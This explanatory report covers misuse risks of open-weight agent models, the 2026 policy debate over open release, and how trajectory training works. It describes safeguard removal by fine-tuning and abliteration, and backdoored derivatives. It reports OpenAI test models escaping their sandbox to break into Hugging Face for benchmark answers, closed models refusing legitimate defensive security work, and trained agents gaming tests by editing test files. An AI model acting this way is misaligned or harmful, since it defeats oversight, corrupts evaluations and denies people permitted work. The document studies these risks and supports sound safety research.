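# Safety and misuse risks of open-weight language model agents that anyone can fine-tune

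## What an open-weight agent is and how it comes to be modified

An open-weight agent is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, connected to tools such as a terminal or a web browser so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Developers now build models for this purpose. The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* describes Muse Glimmer, a model for agent work that Meta released in August 2026 and that runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open for agent work and programming but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek lead the field.

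### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). To produce text, the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The same weights give the model both its ability to write code and its tendency to refuse a request for malware, and they are stored in an ordinary file. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes. The smallest fits in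 2.2 gigabytes and is designed for phones.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the release to include the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. Users can access a closed-weight model only through its developer's own service. They send text and get text back, but the procedure in between is hidden and may include several models as well as processing before and after them.

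"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use it for any downloadable model. In software it means that others can inspect and rebuild the whole product, which for a language model would require the training data and training code. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. K2-Horizon comes much closer than most, with training data, logs and 380 intermediate checkpoints. Usage is unsettled for borderline cases. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), for example, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss models as "partially open", while most writers on safety call them open-weight. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often have little means of enforcing such terms. For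 misuse, publishing the weights matters most, because a person can modify a model without seeing its original training data.

### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and memory and carries out the actions the model specifies. Suppose a user has a small calendar program that wrongly gives February 2100 twenty-nine days, and asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the tools available for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model produces a short piece of structured text that specifies a search of the code for "leap year". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces a command to open the matching file, where the code treats every year divisible by four as a leap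 year and ignores the exception for most century years. The model writes a correction and a command to run the program's tests, and the scaffold saves the correction and runs them. One test fails because of a typing error in the correction. The model fixes the error, runs the tests again through the scaffold and reports that it has finished.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The weights don't change during the attempt, and the model keeps track of the task only through the growing text in its context. Whoever runs the scaffold decides which tools the model gets and whether a person must approve each action. Popular scaffolds include OpenHands, OpenCode, SWE-agent and Claude Code.

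A safety test for an agent has to look at the agent's steps together, because an agent can do harm through a series of commands, none of which looks alarming alone. The grader in the *K2-Horizon* safety tests therefore reads most trajectories whole, including every tool call and its output.

### The stages a released agent has passed through

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The flagship K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, about 10 trillion of them machine-generated. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months at this stage. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is mainly good at continuing text.

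Training after pretraining is called post-training, except for mid-training, a stage between the two that has recently grown in importance. In the textbook sequence, developers first teach the base model to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones, and then train it to work as an agent. Mid-training uses more carefully chosen data and longer documents than pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at NVIDIA in which agent trajectories make up a tenth of the material and the rest is mostly code repositories, proposed code changes and replayed pretraining text. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens and also included agent trajectories. Some current models therefore depart from the textbook sequence and learn from a great many trajectories before their main instruction and safety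 training begins.

Post-training of the K2-Horizon flagship took 13.3 days. The developers trained five specialist versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model. They then trained the merged model on demonstrations to close the gaps found in testing. The material they prepared for these stages included public datasets on safety, mathematics, finance and software engineering.

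Once a model's weights are released, other people can modify them. Some only compress the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Others train the model further. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on up to 100,000 agent trajectories and released the result with the data. Such a modified copy is called a derivative model, and derivatives are now routine. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models on its platform in 2025. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, puts the number of derivatives in the Qwen family alone at 151,448.

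### Four ways of training, and what they cost

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs. For each token in a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so that the token becomes more likely. With agent trajectories, developers usually apply this only to the agent's own words and tool calls. Singhal and colleagues found that also training the model to predict the tools' responses gave worse results after later fine-tuning.

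Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one relative to the other. In a widely used variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to increase a reward based on people's ratings. Preference training can also target a narrow fault. For example, the K2 Team used pairs drawn from their small models' own repetitive output to stop the models from getting stuck in loops.

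Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts according to how well they turn out. An agent in training works on a task in a test environment, and a program scores the outcome, for example by checking whether the code now passes its tests. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely. No one has to write an example solution, so the agent can learn methods that its trainers never demonstrated.

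Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can carry out any of these kinds of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with r = 128, LoRA trains the roughly 1 million numbers in B and A instead of the 16.8 million in W. The correction, called an adapter, is a small file that people can share and add to their own copy of the model.

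The *K2-Horizon* report describes adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model that were trained on 7 billion tokens, which took about 60 hours on 64 graphics processors. Pretraining the same model had used 21.9 trillion tokens, some 3,000 times as many. The adapters speed up text generation and are unrelated to refusal, so these figures indicate the scale of a sizeable LoRA run, not the compute needed for any particular change in behaviour. Many modifications need far less. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

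The gap is this large because a modifier starts with nearly everything the original training produced. Models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and later training mostly redirects it. Safety training normally comes late and takes comparatively few resources, so there is no obvious reason why removing it should take many more resources than adding it. Some changes need hardly any training. Merging the K2-Horizon specialists took a few minutes, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a direct alteration of a model that makes it stop refusing requests.

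### Which safeguards end when the weights are public

The developer of a closed-weight model can combine several safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, monitor for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and take the model offline. Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model.

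| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Users cannot edit the weights directly | Comes with the weights, but users can train or edit it away |
| Input and output filters | Can cover every request | Optional; users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can see how people use the model | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can refuse or remove a customer | There is no account to close |
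| Correction and withdrawal | One change reaches all users | Old copies keep working, and updates are voluntary |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. CBS News reports that when Anthropic discovered that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. A developer would not normally learn of similar use of an open-weight model on a private machine.

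The contrast between open-weight and closed models has limits. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can filter and monitor its own customers. A sharing site can also delete a dangerous derivative, which puts off casual users even if copies survive elsewhere. Meanwhile, users get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and in several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. Still, a determined person with a downloaded copy faces only the safeguards in the weights, usually trained refusal.

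That refusal can be inconsistent even before anyone modifies the model. In ordinary chat, the flagship K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing general harmful requests. As an agent with tools, it fully refused 58.2% of 194 openly malicious tasks. The refusal rate is the share of harmful tasks a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out. The two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also try and fail. The chat and agent tests used different requests, so part of the drop may come from the tasks themselves. But refusal also varied within the agent test. The model refused 84.3% of direct requests in a category of general malicious use, where the wording made the intent plain, and only 23.1% of requests to run malicious code. The *K2-Horizon* report concludes that the model recognises the vocabulary of an attack better than the meaning of the actions.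 The other three open-weight models in the comparison did about as badly on malicious code, though there were few tasks of that kind.

### Three kinds of risk

Modification can lead to harm in three ways, and evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others. For instance, an experiment in which training on a few hundred harmful examples destroys a model's refusals does not show what training on a few hundred ordinary bug fixes would do.

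To get rid of the safeguards, a user with harmful aims may fine-tune the model on harmful examples, edit its internal workings, or download a version from which someone else has already removed them. Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or internal workings that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful ability. The important considerations are how much effort it takes and how much the resulting agent can do that the person could not have done otherwise.

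An honest developer may weaken a model's safety by accident. A company might train an open-weight model on its own repair logs to make it better at programming, with no intention of weakening its refusals. But Casper and colleagues list both benign and hostile fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. A developer who checked only performance benchmarks could easily miss this change. The seven benchmarks behind the main result of *OpenThoughts-Agent*, for example, cover areas such as software engineering, terminal use and finance, and scores of that sort could improve whether or not the model still refused harmful requests. Testing for safety again after training would help this developer, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the refusals.

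The third danger is to a user who downloads a copy that someone else has corrupted. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word or situation triggers it, and publish the result as a useful derivative. Open-weight models often pass through many people in different countries, which gives an attacker more chances to add a backdoor and makes it harder to determine who was responsible. Downloading from a third party is normal practice. The third-largest source of derivatives in the Hugging Face figures is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in convenient formats. A backdoor in a chatbot might produce bad advice, but an agent may hold its user's files and passwords and have permission to run commands, so a backdoor can harm the person who installed the agent, even if they had no ill intent and did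 not modify it.

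## Three views on releasing capable agents openly

In the summer of 2026, open weights became a national political issue in the United States. In early June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its strongest closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Anthropic took both models offline because screening every user was so complicated. OpenAI soon agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Then the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through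 distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

The industry responded on 24 July with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open models. By PPC Land's count, 77 organisations had signed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI.

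People hold roughly three positions on open release. Some argue that publishing a dangerous capability creates a risk that nobody can undo. Others think openness protects people more than it endangers them. A third group would decide case by case, based on tests of the most harm someone could do with the model. These positions overlap more than the public debate suggests. The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

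Both sides also have money at stake, so motive is a poor guide to who is right. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", in a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes. But most of the big companies behind the letter have business interests in open models too, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models even though it had signed the letter.

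### Release as a permanent risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up controls such as the ability to monitor its use or withdraw it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI therefore concludes that open release of a model with dangerous capabilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI does not oppose open models in general, and in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* it calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI".

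The argument gets much of its force from the fact that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, keeping it closed for a while preserves both options. AISI also treats the time before open models match today's best closed ones, which it puts at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, as a window in which defenders can prepare. People with access to the strongest closed systems can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

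In his reply, published on Anthropic's website, Amodei questions the industry letter's assumption that wide access to strong models helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine took a huge government programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Amodei expects that a defence against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. If he is right, defenders would be far behind attackers even if both had the same model.

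Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, and a ban would not prevent this because the government could train the model in secret and never release it. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would also do little to prevent misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

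The argument for delaying a release because it is permanent has two weaknesses. First, a harmless model also stays public forever, so the case for waiting depends on how bad the harm could be. Delaying a useful model also deprives researchers and defenders of it. Second, waiting helps less if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. A three-month delay with no testing would leave everyone knowing no more about the risks, though defenders could still use the time to fix their systems.

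The other objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes something similar. *Beyond the Binary*, a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, notes that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, gives an example. OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, and within weeks of the release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. This objection supports common rules more than abandoning restraint. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He believes China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because that is in its own interest.

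### Openness as protection

The letter's signatories make an economic case and a security case. The economic case is that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The June shutdown lends some support to this last point, because people who relied on Fable 5 lost it when Anthropic took it offline in response to the government's order. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, which worries AISI but is an advantage to these users.

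Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also holds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure, and adds that rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

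The letter relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which many engineers consider more secure because anyone can inspect it. The Centre for Future Generations rejects the comparison because users can remove an open-weight model's safety measures with minimal effort. This objection is right about one kind of risk. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. But if the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, the attacker would have to install the fix and has no reason to. The comparison works better when the user is the potential victim. A hospital that runs an open model wants to know about hidden backdoors and would install a fix, so outside inspection helps it much as it helps users of open-source software.

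Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open models can move risk elsewhere without reducing it. Few countries can train advanced models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to have AI under their own control. If rich countries cut off access to these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation, where there is less oversight.

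Gomes supports this with evidence that people evade restrictions. Export controls on chips led to smuggling, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example shows how many would-be attackers would get hold of a dangerous model if its developer kept it closed. Gomes also points to the huge number of models already public and to popular programs that run them on home computers, away from the monitoring that cloud services allow. Models already released are therefore hard to control, but a developer can still withhold the next one. Gomes's warning about activity moving out of sight also applies to open models, because their use on private computers is already out of sight.

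Gomes describes the benefits and dangers of open weights as inseparable. Instead of unconditional openness, Gomes proposes allowing wide distribution while building checks into the chips that run the models. Those checks would mostly come with new chips, and today's chips will stay in use for years. In the meantime, developers must still choose between publishing weights without such checks and withholding them.

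### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known case of an open model helping defenders began on 9 July 2026, when AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

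Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, using their developers' commercial services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

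On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype on a hacking benchmark. For the test, it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters it uses for customers. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to escape from the test environment onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

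*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) soon gave supporters of open models a second example. In it, Andrew Ng describes asking agents to look for security holes in OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released. Of the agents running on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one stopped partway through and the other was going to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng also reports hearing from security officers frustrated by similar refusals.

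These cases show that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence, and that an available open model can do the work. They also show that closed models are not necessarily safe, since the break-in came from closed models in their own developer's laboratory. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the incident as proof that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

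That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised vetting, before an emergency, a capable model that can run in-house. Giving known defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions is a partial alternative. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. If the company had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to get past the refusals, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside provider and depend on that provider's approval.

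The incident also illustrates the opposing argument. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access. No developer could do that with a published model. The two cases also count only the benefits of open release. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code on a private machine with no provider able to block the work, and an attacker would value it for the same reasons. How much attackers gained from the release is unknown.

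### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Gomes's most technical argument is that keeping weights private does not deal with fine-tuning. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models by uploading example conversations, which the company uses to train a private version that it then runs. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Gomes infers that limiting the distribution of weights addresses one route and leaves "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched".

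The experiment does show that closed weights alone don't protect a model's refusals. But the provider of a fine-tuning service is in a much better position to respond, because it holds the customer's training data, the original model and the modified one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes how an AI agent could audit the modified model before the customer gets to use it. The agent reads the training examples, questions both models and runs tests on them. If the original refuses a harmful request and the modified version complies, that is a strong sign that something is wrong, and the provider can refuse to deploy the model.

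Such checks can fail because customers can disguise harmful training data as innocent, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting this as an unsolved problem. But the modified model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can still monitor what the customer does with it, close the account, delete the modified version, or stop offering fine-tuning altogether.

Damage is also easier to contain with a closed model. Few people need the skill to modify an open model, because one capable team can publish a version without safeguards for everyone else to download, as Tse and colleagues point out. A customer who corrupts a closed model gets no file to share. The consequences therefore differ greatly, even though both kinds of model share a weakness in their training. A closed provider that never looks at its customers' data or activity loses most of this advantage.

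### Release that depends on tests

Holders of the third view think that no single answer to "open or closed?" fits all models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. Özcan and colleagues suggest that, in the most dangerous areas, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.AI, reach a similar conclusion. Their framework is unusual because a leading publisher of open models helped argue for sometimes withholding them.

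The approach depends on three ideas. The first is that a developer should judge an open model by what a capable attacker could turn it into, because others can modify the version it publishes. This requires a malicious fine-tuning test, in which the developer, before release, tries to train the model to do harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

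The second view is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. If an attacker can get equally good help from a model that is already public, releasing another changes little. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, compared the fine-tuned version with other open and closed models, and released gpt-oss after concluding that this version was not substantially more dangerous.

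In staged access, the developer lets a small group use the model first, then more people, and publishes the weights last if all goes well. The developer can watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards while changes are still possible. Z.AI, for example, had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered access through a hosted service, and released the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

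This position addresses the strongest points of the other two. Because a release can't be undone, it puts the effort before release, and it still allows most models to be released. But each of the tools it relies on has a flaw.

Small increases in marginal risk can add up. If a rule allows any release that makes attackers at most 5% more capable than the best public model does, and each new model becomes the baseline for the next, ten releases could make attackers up to about 63% more capable (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. The choice of baseline also matters. A closed model of equal ability is a poor comparison if its provider would catch and ban the person misusing it. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a shifting standard that it set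 internally and applied without outside oversight.

A worst-case test can also underestimate the harm a model could do, because the developer has one team and a few weeks, while the public has years and will have better scaffolds and training methods. Casper and colleagues note that modest extra training and longer reasoning have raised models' abilities well above those advertised. The test can therefore show that harm is possible, but if it finds none, that means only that one team failed to cause harm with the methods it tried.

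Staged access works best for discovering mistakes and unexpected uses. It reveals less about deliberate attackers, who can avoid the monitored stage and wait for the weights to be released.

The deeper disagreement is about who has to prove what. The industry letter supports acting on demonstrated harms. *Beyond the Binary* calls waiting for clear evidence of harm a mistake with potentially serious consequences, because the model is already public by then. Amodei wants to use testing to determine whether open models pose extra risk, which puts him close to the third group in practice despite his pessimism about attackers and defenders. Several AISI researchers are also among Casper's co-authors. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about facts that researchers can investigate.

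### The factual questions behind the disagreement

If ordinary agent training, such as teaching a model to fix bugs, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, then openness creates risks even among honest developers, and their customers can learn little from safety tests on the original model. If refusals survive such training, attention can stay on people who remove them on purpose.

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to whatever abilities the model already had. Further training might also teach it new harmful skills, in which case a developer who tests the model only with its refusals removed will underestimate the danger.

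The capability gap between open agents and the best closed ones affects all three positions. It determines how long AISI has to prepare, much of the marginal risk of a release, and how good a tool defenders have when closed models refuse to help them. A small gap strengthens both the argument that open models are useful and the argument that they are dangerous.

The signatories prefer to act on demonstrated harms, which makes sense if somebody can observe the harms and trace them to a model. But if most misuse happens unseen on private machines, a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

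Finally, it is unclear whether any safeguard built into the weights can last. If a model reliably resisted harmful retraining, there would be much less reason to fear releasing it permanently. If every safeguard eventually fails, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse of that model is when it decides whether to publish, so the quality of the tests behind that decision matters a great deal.

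## What training on coding and tool-use trajectories adds in ability

Training on trajectories can lead a model to carry out a task instead of writing about it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, on records of an agent fixing software. Before this training, the model answered a bug report with a formatted report. After 500 trajectories, it began as agents do, by setting out to understand the problem. After 2,000, about a third of its first responses contained an edit or a command. The study used about 150 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Han measured how well the model predicted a skilled agent's words, not how many bugs it fixed, so the result is stronger evidence of a change in how the model works than of a new skill.

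Researchers often measure coding skill with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, with each problem checked by people for clarity. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and a program then tests the agent's changes.

### How developers build a trajectory dataset

A dataset starts with tasks that a program can check. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made such tasks by introducing bugs into 128 working Python projects, for instance by asking a language model to rewrite a function with a mistake in it or to undo an earlier fix. They kept a bug only if it made a previously passing test fail, so that the same test could show whether an agent had fixed it. A language model also wrote realistic bug reports. The process produced about 50,000 tasks and cost $1,360.

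Next, a strong model (the teacher) attempts the tasks in a scaffold that records every step. Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers discarded the failures and kept at most three successful runs of each task, because too many runs of easy tasks made the trained model worse. They used the remaining 5,016 trajectories to train a second model (the student) to imitate the teacher.

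Current projects follow the same steps with more data. *Marathoner* (2026) had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds, then trained a student with 9 billion parameters on the 40,820 runs that passed every test, about a quarter of the total. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used two teachers in two scaffolds so that the student would not just learn one model's quirks.

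Passing the tests is a crude filter, because a successful run may include bad habits, such as opening the same file repeatedly, which the student also imitates. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranked 155,144 successful runs by how directly the agent worked towards a solution. Students trained on the top-ranked runs did better than students trained on a random selection. Failed runs can also be useful. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of the failed runs, then trained the student only on the steps that looked correct. This raised the student's score by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points from discarding the failed runs.

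### The imitation loss

A trajectory alternates between what the agent receives and what it writes. Let o₀ be the task description, a₀ the agent's first piece of reasoning and tool call, o₁ the tool's result, and so on. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ Σₖ log π_θ(aₜ,ₖ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ,₁, …, aₜ,ₖ₋₁)

where aₜ,ₖ is the k-th token the agent wrote at step t, and π_θ is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. If the student gives the right token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.8 it adds only 0.22.

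The sums include only the agent's tokens. In the calendar repair described earlier, the search command and the correction count towards the loss, but the file's contents and the test program's error message do not. Those results stay in the student's input because it has to learn to respond to them, but it never needs to generate them because the scaffold will supply them. In the demonstrations that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Rufus-Air*, a model from Amazon with an openly documented training recipe, 60.8% of the tokens count towards the loss.

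Models trained by imitation tend to get stuck repeating similar actions. More than a quarter of the *SWE-smith* student's runs contained at least ten similar actions in a row, usually paging through a file, compared with under 4% of the teacher's. Runs with that much repetition failed 89% of the time. The student probably gets stuck because it gets into situations the teacher avoided, so the demonstrations don't show how to get out of them.

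### How reinforcement learning takes over

Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the model on its own attempts. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and the tests give attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The procedure then computes an advantage, which compares that reward with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. In simplified form, training increases the sum of Âᵢ · log π_θ(τᵢ), where τᵢ is the whole attempt and the log-probability again covers only the agent's own tokens. Imitation gives every demonstration the same positive weight, whereas reinforcement learning gives successful attempts a positive weight and failures a negative one. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

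If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) selected 2,699 tasks from 36,884 candidates. In a pool without this selection, their screening model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved another 13.4%.

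Training on demonstrations usually comes before reinforcement learning, which can only help a model that already succeeds sometimes. The demonstrations don't have to come from a stronger model. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it got the format of commands wrong. They had it attempt each of their training tasks ten times and trained it on its 6,548 successful attempts, which raised its score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%.

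This training reinforces any behaviour that passes the tests, including cheating. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's change history, which may contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. The researchers then hid the history and withheld the tests until the agent had finished.

### How much models have gained

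In April 2025, training on the 5,016 *SWE-smith* trajectories raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%, then the best result for an open-weight model. Newer recipes reach much higher scores; *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports an increase from 22.0% to 64.0% for a model of similar size.

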